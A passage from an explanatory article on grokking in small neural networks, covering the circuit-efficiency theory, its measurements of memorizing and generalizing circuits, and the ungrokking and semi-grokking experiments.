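or about 1,684 pairs, 13% of the table. On the full table, the lookup network's margin is less than a seventh of the best network's at equal norm. The figure of 1,684 is a lower limit for this norm and type of network, since a more economical memorizing circuit would move the crossing up. It also assumes enough room for the 3,368 neurons that the lookup table would need at that point. It is not an estimate for transformers. For these simple networks, though, the theorem does rule out the case in which memorization stays cheaper all the way to the full table.

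*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) directly addresses partial training sets. It studies the same type of network but measures the norm by the largest absolute value of any weight. This choice comes from research showing that, when every update uses all of the training data, AdamW can settle only at points that satisfy the conditions for a minimum of the loss under a cap on the largest weight. That is awkward for the theory of circuit efficiency, because Varma and colleagues used AdamW in this way but measured the norm by the sum of squared weights. The monotonicity argument still holds with the new norm, since it works for any norm, but the formula for dividing strength does not, because the largest weight in a network is not the sum of the largest weights in its circuits.

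Mohamadi and colleagues prove that about $p^{5/3}$ training pairs, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for generalization if the network has perfect training accuracy and a margin close to the largest possible for its norm. Their bound on the test error is proportional, again up to logarithmic factors, to

$$\sqrt{\frac{p^{5/3}}{D}}$$

A network that has only memorized has a high test error, so with enough data it cannot be among these low-norm solutions. For p = 113, $p^{5/3}$ is about 2,640 pairs, or 21% of the table. The theorem does not specify the constant factors, so this number is less informative than the trend, which is that the share of the table that suffices halves when *p* becomes eight times as large.

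A second theorem in the paper shows why low norm matters for this result. Early in training, a wide network behaves much like a kernel method, which combines fixed features without learning new ones. Such a method treats the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so addition is no easier for it than any version of the task with the symbols shuffled. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that a kernel method needs some constant share of the table, however large *p* is, before its squared error falls much below that of a model that always outputs zero. They leave open whether the same holds for accuracy, since a model can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first. If it does, there is a range of dataset sizes too small for the early kind of solution to generalize but large enough for the later, low-norm kind.

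Neither group proves that training reaches the least-norm solution. The closest result is an earlier one by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li, which both papers cite. Lyu and Li showed that once the loss is low enough, gradient descent on networks of this type changes the proportions among the weights until they satisfy the first-order conditions for least norm at a fixed margin, even without weight decay. A solution can meet these conditions without having the least norm. For experimental evidence, Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks on 2p^(5/3) pairs with an extremely small penalty on the largest weight. They found that the largest weight did not grow with *p*, which is also true of the low-norm solution they had constructed by hand.

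### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues derive four predictions from the theory:

1. As the training set grows, memorizing circuits need more norm to produce logits of a given size, and generalizing circuits need the same norm as before.
2. A network that has grokked loses its generalization when training continues on a dataset below the critical size, which they call ungrokking. Plotted against the size of the reduced dataset, final test accuracy changes abruptly near the threshold.
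3. Final test accuracy after ungrokking does not depend on the strength of weight decay.
4. Training from scratch near the critical size can lead to semi-grokking, a delayed rise in test accuracy that stops at a middling level.

The prediction about norms is a measurable version of the theory's basic claim. The argument for a threshold would fail if memorizing circuits did not need a larger parameter norm as the dataset grew, or if generalizing circuits did.

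Ungrokking follows from the threshold, provided that training continues long enough to reach a better minimum. Below the critical size the memorizing circuit is more efficient, so weight decay should shift a grokked network back from generalizing to memorizing. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old ability while it learns from new data, but removing examples should be enough to cause ungrokking, without adding new ones. An abrupt transition also requires either a κ near or above 2 or test inputs similar enough that the memorizing circuit outweighs the generalizing one on most of them at about the same dataset size. The transition is independent of the strength of weight decay only if the two circuits share a scaling exponent, at least approximately.

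Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory allows semi-grokking but does not imply it. In the winner-takes-all case, where κ is 2 or more, a run near the threshold generalizes either fully or not at all, perhaps depending on its random starting weights. Even if the circuits share strength, test accuracy settles at an intermediate level only if the generalizing circuit has a larger logit than the memorizing circuit on some unseen inputs and a smaller one on others. Failing to find semi-grokking would therefore not have refuted the theory, but a stable example would be evidence that circuits can share strength.

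## Measurement: what each circuit costs and how strong it is

Researchers can test the prediction about norms by training networks that contain only one kind of circuit and comparing how large their weights must be to produce logits of a given size. Varma and colleagues did this for addition modulo 113, training a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons with AdamW on all the training pairs at every step.

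### Networks with a single circuit

Varma and colleagues trained networks that only memorize by giving every training pair a random answer. Random answers follow no rule, so a network can get them right only by memorizing them, and the researchers therefore attributed its entire parameter norm to memorization. To get networks that only generalize, they trained on large parts of the table with the correct answers and kept the networks in which the wave pattern of the trigonometric rule described earlier accounted for more than 95% of the norm of the logits.

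Each run gives the training set size, the parameter norm at the end of training and the logit of the correct answer. Varma and colleagues varied the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and the amount of weight decay, so the runs cover each kind of circuit at many strengths.

A network may have a larger norm only because it is more confident, so comparing norms directly would be misleading. Varma and colleagues therefore sorted the runs into six bands by the size of the correct logit and plotted norm against dataset size within each band. Each curve shows how the norm needed for the same confidence changes with dataset size.

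The curves rise for the memorizing networks, which need more norm to produce the same logits when they have more random answers to store. The curves are flat for the generalizing networks. Both results agree with the prediction, but the rise is more informative because the theoretical argument rules out a decrease in the norm needed for memorization but is consistent with an increase too slow to notice.

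The curves support the existence of a critical dataset size, which is where the two sets of curves would cross, but individual runs differ too much to locate that point precisely.

### Large differences between runs

Two networks trained with the same settings but different seeds can need quite different norms to produce the same logits. The memorizing networks have a much wider range of norms than the generalizing ones, and the most efficient memorizing networks need smaller norms than some of the generalizing ones. The claim that generalizing circuits are more efficient on large datasets therefore applies to typical circuits.

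The spread also hides a relationship the theory predicts, that logits grow with norm. The trend isn't visible when all the generalizing runs are plotted together, which Varma and colleagues attribute to the mixing of seeds. Runs that share a seed and dataset size, and differ only in weight decay, form stripes in which logits do grow with norm.

Filan asked how such a simple task could have so many solutions that differ in efficiency. Varma replied that the trigonometric rule is a family of algorithms. Networks differ in which frequencies they use, how many, and how strongly they weight each one. He added that gradient descent does not reliably find the best solution from every starting point.

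The choice of frequencies can greatly affect the margin. In the earlier five-frequency example, the correct answer scored about 2.4 higher than the best wrong one. With frequencies 1 to 5, the correct answer still scores 5, but its nearest neighbor scores 4.92, so the margin is only 0.08. A circuit with these frequencies would need logits almost 30 times as large to reach the same margin as the earlier example. A network is unlikely to learn such a poor set, but milder differences of this kind could account for some of the spread.

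The example also shows a weakness in the measurement. The equal-logit curves use the size of the correct logit, but the loss depends on how far that logit exceeds the others. If a wave of a given height requires the same parameter norm at every frequency, the two circuits would look equally efficient on the plot, even though one is far worse at lowering the loss.

### Splitting the logits of one network

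Both circuits are present at once during grokking, so their contributions have to be separated within one network. Varma and colleagues do this with a method from *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), which studies how networks learn other mathematical operations of the same general type as modular addition.

The method starts by listing the network's logits for all 113 answers to all 12,769 pairs. That makes a vector *Z* with 113³, or about 1.44 million, entries. A circuit that follows the trigonometric rule exactly can only produce combinations of 56 patterns $Z_k$, one for each frequency *k* from 1 to 56. Each pattern lists the values that the cosine in the earlier logit formula takes at that frequency. The patterns are at right angles to one another, so one can measure separately how much of each is in *Z*. Added up, they form the trigonometric part:

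$$Z_T=\sum_{k=1}^{56}\frac{Z\cdot Z_k}{\|Z_k\|^2}\,Z_k$$

The memorizing algorithm is unknown, so Varma and colleagues treat the remainder, $Z-Z_T$, as the memorizing circuit's contribution. They assume that no third kind of circuit has much effect on the loss.

The 95% standard for a generalizing network is less strict than it looks. A vector of random logits would have only about 0.6% of its length in the 56 directions, out of 1.44 million, but a memorizing circuit's logits are not random. On the training pairs, the circuit gives a high logit to the same answer as the rule does, so its output overlaps with the wave patterns. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their split tends to overestimate the generalizing circuit and underestimate the memorizing one. In some runs, the memorizing part even has a large negative logit for the correct answer on training pairs.

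For a pure lookup table, with a logit of 1 for the correct answer on every training pair and zeros everywhere else, the formula wrongly attributes some of the correct logit to the trigonometric part. That share is almost exactly the fraction of all pairs used for training. With 30% of the pairs, a network that has learned nothing about addition would seem to get about 30% of its correct logit from the rule. A lookup table for 96% of the pairs would pass the 95% test for a purely generalizing network, though its errors on the remaining pairs would show that it hadn't generalized.

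### One run, step by step

With this split, Varma and colleagues followed both circuits through the single grokking run mentioned at the start, which they had picked at random.

| Training step | What the measurements show |
|---|---|
| 200 | Training accuracy is perfect, the test loss has risen, and the parameter norm is at its maximum |
| 200 to 1,500 | The norm falls while both correct logits rise, and the trigonometric logit overtakes the memorizing one |
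| 3,500 | The test loss starts to fall |
| From 4,000 | The memorizing logit is near zero and the trigonometric logit falls, but the test loss keeps improving |
| 6,000 | The network generalizes well |

The order of events fits the theory. The memorizing circuit comes first and the norm peaks with it, then the generalizing circuit takes over at a lower norm. The simple model doesn't explain two details. Between steps 200 and 1,500, both logits grow even though the total weight norm shrinks, which cannot happen if each circuit keeps its shape and is only scaled up or down. Varma and colleagues suggest that training is removing weights that neither circuit needs. They think the remaining gains after step 4,000 come from removing wrong answers that the memorizing circuit still gives on test pairs.

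The trigonometric logit also becomes the larger of the two at least 2,000 steps before the test loss begins to fall, whereas in the two-circuit model, test accuracy jumps as soon as the generalizing circuit is stronger. Part of the gap is probably measurement error, because the split overstates the generalizing circuit's strength and so makes it appear to overtake the memorizing circuit too early.

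### Relative strength and dataset size

The split can also be used to compare how strong the circuits are at the end of training. If memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows, the generalizing circuit should end up with a larger share of the logits. Training from scratch on a small training set takes very long, so Varma and colleagues used their ungrokking runs, which begin from a network that already generalizes.

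Among runs with similar parameter norms, the ratio of the trigonometric logit to the memorizing logit rises steadily with dataset size. The training sets ranged from 390 to 1,494 pairs, and over this roughly fourfold range the ratio changes by a factor of about a million.

The overlap between the two parts cannot explain a change of that size, because the same increase in data would raise the apparent ratio for the pure lookup table only about fourfold. Still, the steady direction of the change is better evidence than its size. The figure of a million is not a reliable measure of relative strength, because the denominator is a remainder that the method is known to underestimate, and a ratio becomes enormous when its denominator is close to zero.

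Taken at face value, the number could also be used to estimate the scaling exponent κ, but only if norm and logits are related by a power law. If the squared norm of the memorizing circuit grows in proportion to the dataset, as in the earlier illustration, the ratio of strengths grows as the dataset size to the power κ/(2 − κ). A millionfold change over this range requires a power of about 10, and hence a κ of about 1.8, compared with the 1.2 used in the simulations.

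### The failed power law

After the paper came out, Shah wrote that he and his colleagues had tried to derive quantitative predictions from the theory and that these had turned out badly. They had originally guessed that real networks follow the power law, but almost all the evidence they collected, including the efficiency measurements, seemed to falsify this. He left open the possibility that they had overlooked a confounding factor or had not measured quite the right thing.

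Without the power law, the numbers in several of the simple model's results no longer apply. There is no reason to expect real circuits to divide their strength 8 to 1, or in any other ratio the formula gives. The dividing line at κ = 2 also has no direct meaning, because a real circuit has no single κ.

A weaker version of the argument survives. Let $h_i(w)$ be the squared norm that circuit *i* needs at strength *w*, whatever the shape of that function. If two circuits give the same logits on the training data and share the work at a minimum of the total loss, a little extra strength must cost the same in both:

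$$h_1'(w_1)=h_2'(w_2)$$

Two circuits can stably share strength if each further increase in a circuit's strength adds more to the weight decay penalty than the last. If each increase adds less, it is better to put all the strength into one circuit. Under the power law, the exponent alone determines which case holds. With a more complicated penalty curve, the same two circuits might share strength at one logit size and not at another.

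The critical dataset size also becomes less definite, because it might depend on the strength of weight decay, as it would if the two circuits had different exponents. The equal-logit curves avoid this problem because they compare networks with similar logits and don't depend on any assumption about how parameter norm grows with logit size. The failure therefore doesn't affect the measured difference between memorizing and generalizing networks, but it does undermine the calculations based on that difference.

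Varma still thinks the measured efficiencies of the two circuits could be used to predict how much better a network performs on training examples than on test examples at any dataset size. He told Filan that if logits grow slowly enough with norm, a little memorization should remain even in a network trained on plenty of data, which should make performance slightly better on training examples. He said that this gap does exist, but he had not yet tried to predict its size. The prediction would be a demanding test because it requires knowing the efficiency curves, not just which circuit is more efficient.

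### Are random answers a fair substitute?

Shah named the use of random answers as one possible confounding factor. The theory is about the memorizing circuit in a network that is learning addition, but the measured networks had no addition to learn.

A network that memorizes correct answers can store one entry for both (a, b) and (b, a), because the two pairs have the same answer. Random answers to such mirrored pairs almost always differ, so each pair needs its own entry. Sharing entries saves about 15% of them on a random 30% of the table and nearly half on the full table. Measurements that use random answers may therefore overstate both the resources memorization needs and how quickly that need grows as more of the table is included.

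There is evidence that networks take the shortcut. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and modular division. Before grokking, test accuracy was near zero on division, where order matters. On addition it was well above chance and matched the share of test pairs that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and looking up the result. Merrill and colleagues therefore say the early network is not strictly memorizing.

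The random-answer networks also differ from the memorizing circuit in a grokking run because Varma and colleagues measured them at the end of training, after weight decay had had time to remove anything unnecessary. At step 200 of a grokking run, the memorizing circuit hasn't had that time, so its parameter norm is probably larger than it needs to be. The random-answer networks are therefore a better guide to where training settles, which is what the theory is mainly about, than to the state from which grokking starts.

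*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also uses random answers, but to measure how long networks of different sizes take to memorize. It predicts from trends in its measured learning times that the range of network sizes that reliably grok shrinks as the modulus grows. Consistent with this, no network size in the study showed a delay in all ten seeds for the moduli 193, 197 and 199. This suggests that random answers give some real information about how fast networks memorize, but it isn't evidence about their norm.

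### The cleanup phase

Other researchers have looked for the two mechanisms inside networks that are learning a real task. Nanda and colleagues did so before the theory of circuit efficiency existed. They split the logits in a similar way but used only the five frequencies of the finished network, which gives two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five frequencies are left in the logits. It falls as the generalizing circuit becomes able to do the task by itself.
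- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training data when the five frequencies are removed. It shows how well the network could do by memorization alone.

Using five frequencies instead of 56 makes the separation cleaner. In the lookup-table example above, removing them would take away only about 3% of the correct logit. Nanda and colleagues divided the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss | Sum of squared weights |
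|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High | |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat | Falls smoothly |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly | Drops sharply |

The rise in excluded loss is the best evidence here for competition. With the five frequencies removed, the network does worse and worse on the training data, while its training loss with all frequencies in place barely changes. If it had kept what it memorized and only added a rule, it would still do well on that data without those frequencies. The network is therefore losing its memorized answers as it learns the rule. By the end, hardly any memorization is left. When Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions through which the neurons pass the five frequencies to the logits, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73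 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

The fall in the weight norm is consistent with weight decay causing the switch from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one, but it doesn't measure how efficient either circuit is. Weight decay also shrinks weights that do nothing, so the norm can fall even if the network doesn't switch to a more efficient circuit.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same three phases, with some overlap, in the other operations they studied. Test performance again improved only during cleanup. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and apply them to copies of the network saved earlier in training. This requires a task whose rule is already understood. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) could apply the method to a different task because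 that task's rule is a fixed checkerboard pattern on a 48 by 48 grid of inputs.

### A few neurons take over

Merrill and colleagues looked at individual neurons instead of logits. Their main task was sparse parity, in which the input is a list of 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The three positions are the same for every input, and the network has to learn which they are. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

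To see how many neurons mattered, Merrill and colleagues removed neurons in order of the size of their incoming weights, smallest first, as long as the predictions stayed the same. Early in training, the remaining network was large. When test accuracy jumped, the remaining network shrank to six neurons in three of the runs and eight in the other two. These sizes are plausible for a circuit that computes the rule, since the researchers could construct such circuits by hand with six neurons and with eight. A circuit with four neurons also exists, but none of the five runs produced it.

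The small group of neurons that later dominated the network had about the same average norm as the others until shortly before the jump. Their norm then grew rapidly, while the norms of most other neurons shrank toward zero. At the same time, the small group became able to reproduce the full network's predictions, and the remaining neurons became worse at it.

This experiment matches the theory well because Merrill and colleagues trained with the hinge loss, which is exactly zero for an example once its margin reaches 1. After that, larger logits no longer reduce the loss on that example and only weight decay continues to act, so training approximates the search for the smallest norm at a fixed margin. Merrill and colleagues connect the shrinking of the network with the point at which the training loss approaches zero and the weight penalty takes over. The experiment shows one group replacing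 another, but it doesn't measure their difference in efficiency, because they did not compare the weight norms that the large and small groups need to produce equal logits.

Merrill and colleagues call the two groups "largely distinct", which seems to conflict with Varma's remark that the two circuits in his networks share weights far more than chance would produce. Both observations may be right. Merrill and colleagues' network had 1,000 neurons for a rule that needs six, so there was plenty of room for separate circuits. In a transformer that learns addition, every calculation passes through the same representation of the input numbers. Varma and colleagues have published no figures on the overlap, which makes a closer comparison difficult.

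### Memorizing wrong answers and learning the rule

In ordinary grokking, the two circuits give the same answer on every training example, so it is hard to tell which one produced it. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, avoided this problem by mislabeling some of the training examples. A network that outputs those wrong labels must have memorized them.

The network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons and was trained on addition modulo 97. In the main experiment, the training set was half of the addition table, about 4,700 pairs, and 35% of these had random answers. Without weight decay, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training set, including the wrong answers, and nearly 100% on unseen pairs.

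To find out which neurons did what, Doshi and colleagues measured how close each neuron's weights came to a single wave. They split each weight vector into frequencies, with strengths $\tilde u_1,\tilde u_2,\dots$, and calculated

$$\text{IPR}=\frac{\sum_j|\tilde u_j|^4}{\bigl(\sum_j|\tilde u_j|^2\bigr)^2}$$

This inverse participation ratio is large if one frequency dominates and falls to 1/97 if all are equally strong. The neurons formed two groups, one with high values and one with low values.

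Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the neurons that had the lowest values, the network gradually lost the wrong answers it had memorized but continued to do well on unseen pairs. When they started with the highest values, it lost its accuracy on unseen pairs but kept the memorized wrong answers. Because either ability can be removed while the other remains, this is stronger evidence for two separable mechanisms than a measurement that only follows them over time.

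With weight decay set to 5, the network memorized only some of the wrong answers. At 15 it memorized practically none, and training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of examples with correct answers, while test accuracy was 100%. This network first learned to answer both sets well and then suddenly lost the wrong answers, which made cleanup visible as a drop in training accuracy. At 20 the network first generalized and then lost everything it had learned as its weights collapsed. These settings are strong, since at this experiment's learning rate a value of 5 removes 5% of every weight per step, compared with 0.1% in the run by Nanda and colleagues.

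Weight decay removes memorization first, as expected if memorization needs more weight norm for what it achieves. However, this competition differs from ordinary grokking, where both circuits fit the training data perfectly. Here, giving up the wrong answers raises the training loss, so the weights shrink while the fit to the training data gets worse. The networks also minimized squared error, which, unlike cross-entropy, does not push the logits to keep growing.

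With more weight decay, the number of low-value neurons fell and the number of high-value ones rose, which Doshi and colleagues describe as a conversion of memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. This suggests something closer to Varma's picture of circuits cannibalizing each other than to two fixed circuits changing in strength. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had a similar effect in these networks. Doshi and colleagues think it favors the rule because many neurons carry the same frequency and can replace one another. If so, parameter norm is only one of the factors that can favor a generalizing circuit.

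Stronger weight decay allowed networks to generalize from a smaller share of the table, which seems to contradict the theory's prediction that the critical dataset size does not depend on weight decay. But these networks started from random weights and trained for only 2,000 steps. Stronger weight decay may have caused them to generalize sooner, within those 2,000 steps.

### Whole networks before and after

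More recent studies have compared the whole network's norm before and after grokking, across more runs. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) covers addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, with one seed per combination of settings. In the median run, the norm at grokking was 42% of the norm at memorization, which reduces the weight penalty by more than 80%. In the two-circuit simulation, the corresponding figure was 56%.

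*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports 293 runs on modular addition, modular multiplication and sparse parity. The delay between memorization and generalization grew with the logarithm of the ratio of the memorizing network's squared norm to that of the later generalizing network, with a correlation of 0.91. A logarithmic relationship is plausible because weight decay shrinks the weights by a fixed proportion at each step, so halving the norm takes the same time from any starting point.

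Generalizing networks were consistently smaller across these varied settings. This is weaker evidence for efficiency than the equal-logit curves, because the two states of a network may also differ in logit size and in how many useless weights remain. In the run that Varma and colleagues followed, the norm was already falling well before the test loss improved.

A fall in norm also does not show that norm is what matters. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a companion to the study of delays, tracks how widely a network's internal representations are spread over different directions. In a control experiment with 30 runs that matched the networks' norms, it found that a collapse of this spread was a more immediate signal of generalization than the norm. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz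 and colleagues, 2026) compares solutions by the local learning coefficient, which is lower when there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss. It derives formulas for the coefficient in small networks and describes grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high coefficient to a generalizing one with a low coefficient. On this account, the generalizing solution is still the simpler one, but simplicity is measured by the local learning coefficient rather than parameter norm.

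## Intervention: shrinking the dataset and training near the threshold

Networks that grok end up with smaller norms, but the falling norm could be a side effect of something else. A stricter test is to change the dataset and see whether the network responds as the theory predicts. Removing enough training examples should make a network that has already learned the rule go back to memorizing.

### Taking examples away

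Varma and colleagues trained their one-layer transformer on all 12,769 pairs of the addition table until it settled at 100% accuracy. They then continued training on a small subset of those pairs, with weight decay still on, and tested the network on the rest of the table. In one sweep, they used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs (3% to 12% of the table), each about 25% larger than the last, and ran ten random seeds at each size.

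All 70 runs started with perfect test accuracy, and training accuracy stayed perfect to the end. On small subsets, the network ungrokked, with test accuracy falling to nearly zero. On medium-sized subsets, test accuracy fell to an intermediate level. On large enough subsets, the network remained highly accurate on the pairs that were no longer in the training set.

The test pairs are unusual here because the network had trained on them in the first phase. It may have memorized the whole table and then lost the entries for the removed pairs. Splitting the logits cannot distinguish a memorized table from a learned rule, since a perfect lookup table for all 12,769 pairs produces the same logits, up to a constant, as adding up all 56 waves of the trigonometric rule with equal weights. The runs on larger subsets are more informative because the network kept answering the removed pairs correctly,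 although training no longer rewarded those answers and weight decay kept shrinking every weight. Separate table entries would probably have faded, whereas a rule survives because it also produces the answers for the remaining pairs.

Varma and colleagues call the change in final accuracy a sharp transition, but in an appendix they also describe it as a smooth function of dataset size. Both descriptions are reasonable. The sweep from 390 to 1,494 pairs covers less than a tenth of the possible dataset sizes, so the change is steep relative to the full range. Within the sweep, accuracy rises gradually with dataset size and reaches about 0.7 at 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues would expect such a curve if the generalizing circuit outweighs the memorizing one on a steadily growing number of inputs, but in their two-circuit model every test input switches at once.

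Final accuracy hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, and the curves for different strengths overlap almost perfectly, as the theory predicts. This rules out a strong dependence, but a weak one could have gone unnoticed. In the earlier example with unequal scaling exponents, a tenfold change in weight decay moved the threshold by only about 8%, which would be hard to see between dataset sizes that are 25% apart.

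Weight decay should still affect how fast a network ungroks, because a weaker penalty pushes the network less strongly toward the more efficient circuit. Varma told Filan he was fairly sure he remembered ungrokking taking longer with less weight decay, but the paper does not include this result. He also agreed that the theory predicts that a threshold exists but not where it lies. The experiment tests the shape of the curve and its independence from weight decay, and the threshold's location has to be measured.

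Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine other tasks involving modular arithmetic or compositions of permutations. They again started from networks trained on the full dataset, then trained them for 100,000 steps on a subset. Test accuracy fell below 100% in many cases, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the transition point did not depend on weight decay.

The exceptions may be consistent with the theory. If weaker weight decay slows ungrokking, a run may stop at 100,000 steps before its accuracy has finished falling, which would make the transition point appear to depend on weight decay. A task on which accuracy barely falls may have a threshold below the smallest subset tried. However, these explanations could account for almost any exception, so they need to be tested with longer runs and smaller subsets.

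### Forgetting without new data

Varma and colleagues regard ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting about which their theory makes more precise predictions.

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) gives an example of ordinary forgetting, caused by new training data, in a network that had already grokked. Singh and colleagues took a transformer that had learned arithmetic modulo 113 and trained it further on arithmetic modulo 107. It learned the new task quickly and lost the old one almost immediately. The two tasks share most of their structure but often require different answers. For example, 60 plus 70 is 17 modulo 113 and 23 modulo 107. When Singh and colleagues used distillation, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of another network that already knows a task, accuracy on the old task stayed nearly perfect.

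In ungrokking, the old rule still gives the right answer on every remaining pair, so training has no errors to correct. Some other pressure must favor the lookup table, and weight decay is the obvious candidate. Ungrokking is therefore better evidence for the theory than forgetting after a change of task would be.

The abruptness of the loss is a less convincing way to distinguish ungrokking from ordinary forgetting. Varma told Filan that ordinary forgetting should be more gradual as the dataset shrinks. But the paper does not plot a comparable curve for ordinary forgetting, and the curve for ungrokking is fairly smooth across the seven dataset sizes tested.

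Filan also asked whether the theory could explain why elastic weight consolidation helps against catastrophic forgetting. This method slows changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Varma said it could not do so directly. The method seems to assume that different abilities depend on different weights, and the theory does not address whether circuits are separated in that way.

The theory might also apply to grokking without weight decay, if some other kind of efficiency favors the generalizing solution. Filan proposed taking a network that has grokked in this way and training it further on subsets of different sizes. Varma agreed that the theory predicts a critical dataset size there too, but cautioned that dataset size might not be the right quantity to vary for some kinds of efficiency. Finding a threshold would support the idea that circuits compete, but it would not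 support parameter norm as the measure of efficiency.

### Which rival explanations it counts against

Small datasets might prevent grokking because they make the rule too hard to find. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) develops a version of this idea in which training moves along a graph whose points are different ways of solving the task. Removing examples removes links from the graph. Below a critical dataset size, no path leads from memorization to the rule, however long training lasts.

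This explains why a network that starts from random weights fails on a small dataset, but it does not explain ungrokking, because a network that has already learned the rule does not need a path to it. If the links work in both directions, a network that has the rule should keep it when they are removed, yet Varma and colleagues saw the network return to memorization. The account could be fixed by assuming that the links work in only one direction, but then something has to determine that direction. A difference in efficiency is one candidate.

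Shah made a similar argument against explanations based on representations when he replied to readers after the paper came out. These are explanations according to which grokking is slow because the network must first find a useful representation of the numbers, such as placing them on a circle. Shah argued that if they were right, a grokked network should not ungrok, because it already has that representation. Varma was more cautious when speaking with Filan, and said that such an explanation would need an additional factor.

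Ungrokking refutes the claim that finding the representation is all that matters, but it is compatible with an account that combines representations with a pressure toward more efficient solutions. Ziming Liu and others had shown, for a simple addition task, that perfect generalization occurs once there is enough data to determine the structured representation. Removing examples could push a network back below that point, and weight decay might then erode the structure.

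Shah argued against the idea that training wanders at random among equally good solutions. If a network can wander away from the rule, it should eventually do so on an unchanged dataset as well. He said that this did not happen in their experiments, although they often trained for much longer than it took to grok. (*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) does report such a loss of generalization, but after about ten million steps without weight decay, which puts it outside the theory's assumptions.) If a network cannot wander away, neither ungrokking nor semi-grokking should occur.

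But the dilemma assumes that the dataset does not affect where the random walk takes the network. Far more settings of the weights fit 390 pairs than fit 4,000, and most of the extra ones presumably do not follow the rule. A network that spends time in each region of solutions in proportion to its size could therefore keep following the rule on a large dataset and stop following it on a small one. A better objection to the random walk is that Varma and colleagues used the whole training set for every update, which removes the usual source of randomness in training, the use of a different sample of examples at each step.

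Ungrokking also fits theories that measure simplicity by something other than parameter norm. Cullen and colleagues' account, which roughly counts the ways to change the weights without raising the loss, might lead to a similar threshold. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derives one from the training dynamics of two-layer networks. The features that neurons learn correspond to peaks of a function whose shape depends on the training data. The peaks for generalizing features persist only with enough data; otherwise, the peaks lead to features that do not generalize. A network at a peak that disappears when the dataset shrinks would have to move, which is a plausible mechanism for ungrokking. Tian presents this theory as a foundation for circuit efficiency.

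According to Shah, two other explanations of grokking make no clear prediction about ungrokking. One attributes the delay in grokking to large starting weights, and the other to slingshots, which are recurring spikes in the loss. The lack of a prediction doesn't refute either explanation. Shah's view was that a partial hypothesis covers only some questions, and experiments on other questions can't count against it.

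### Stopping halfway

Ungrokking starts from a network that has already learned the rule, while semi-grokking starts from random weights and uses a training set close to the critical size. Under the theory, semi-grokking can occur only if the memorizing and generalizing circuits can coexist, each at partial strength. Varma and colleagues did not know beforehand whether this could happen in their transformers.

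The experiment is hard for several reasons. The time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, and the critical size was well below the smallest dataset on which anyone had shown grokking. Different seeds also produce circuits with different efficiencies, so each run has its own threshold. Finally, accuracy changes steeply with the balance between the circuits, so it would be middling only in a narrow range.

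Varma and colleagues dealt with this by training many networks on datasets somewhat larger than their best estimate of the typical threshold. They hoped that a few runs would by chance have an unusually inefficient generalizing circuit or an unusually efficient memorizing one, making the two about equally efficient. They used 20 sizes from 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table, with ten seeds at each size.

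Of the 200 runs, at least six clearly showed semi-grokking when training ended. In one of them, test accuracy finished at 83%. Many more runs stayed at middling test accuracy for millions of epochs, or passed through several plateaus, before generalizing fully. Others did not generalize at all. The six runs show that middling accuracy can last a very long time, but six in 200 is a poor estimate of how common semi-grokking is, because the experiment was designed to catch rare coincidences.

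In the 83% run, test accuracy spiked several times before settling, and training loss kept fluctuating within a fixed range. Both suggest that instability may play some part, but Varma and colleagues left them for later work. They note that most of their experiments had no slingshots, which is a good reason to think grokking doesn't generally depend on them. Slingshots may still have mattered in this run, where a spike could perhaps have moved the network from one circuit to another.

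### One run over 32 million epochs

The paper follows one run with 1,532 training pairs in detail. Varma and colleagues say openly that they cherry-picked it.

| Epoch | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 million | Test accuracy rises to about 0.55 |
| 8 to 18 million | Test accuracy stays there |
| 18 million | The parameter norm suddenly drops and test accuracy rises to 1 |
| 32 million | The test loss rises, for unknown reasons |

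For comparison, the ordinary grokking run described earlier generalized well by step 6,000. The run with 1,532 pairs took 3,000 times as long.

Varma and colleagues interpret the plateau as a balance between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit of similar efficiency. They think training then found a more efficient generalizing circuit, which had taken longer to learn. The sudden drop in norm supports this second claim, since a more efficient circuit should let the network fit the same examples with smaller weights. Their interpretation does not explain the late rise in test loss.

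The evidence for balance during the plateau is weaker, because the split of the logits described earlier is not reliable enough to confirm it and the plateau could have other causes. For example, *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) shows that a specially structured training set can limit the test accuracy a network reaches by grokking. Such a limit seems unlikely here, because each number appears about 27 times in a random set of 1,532 pairs and the same training set later allowed full accuracy.

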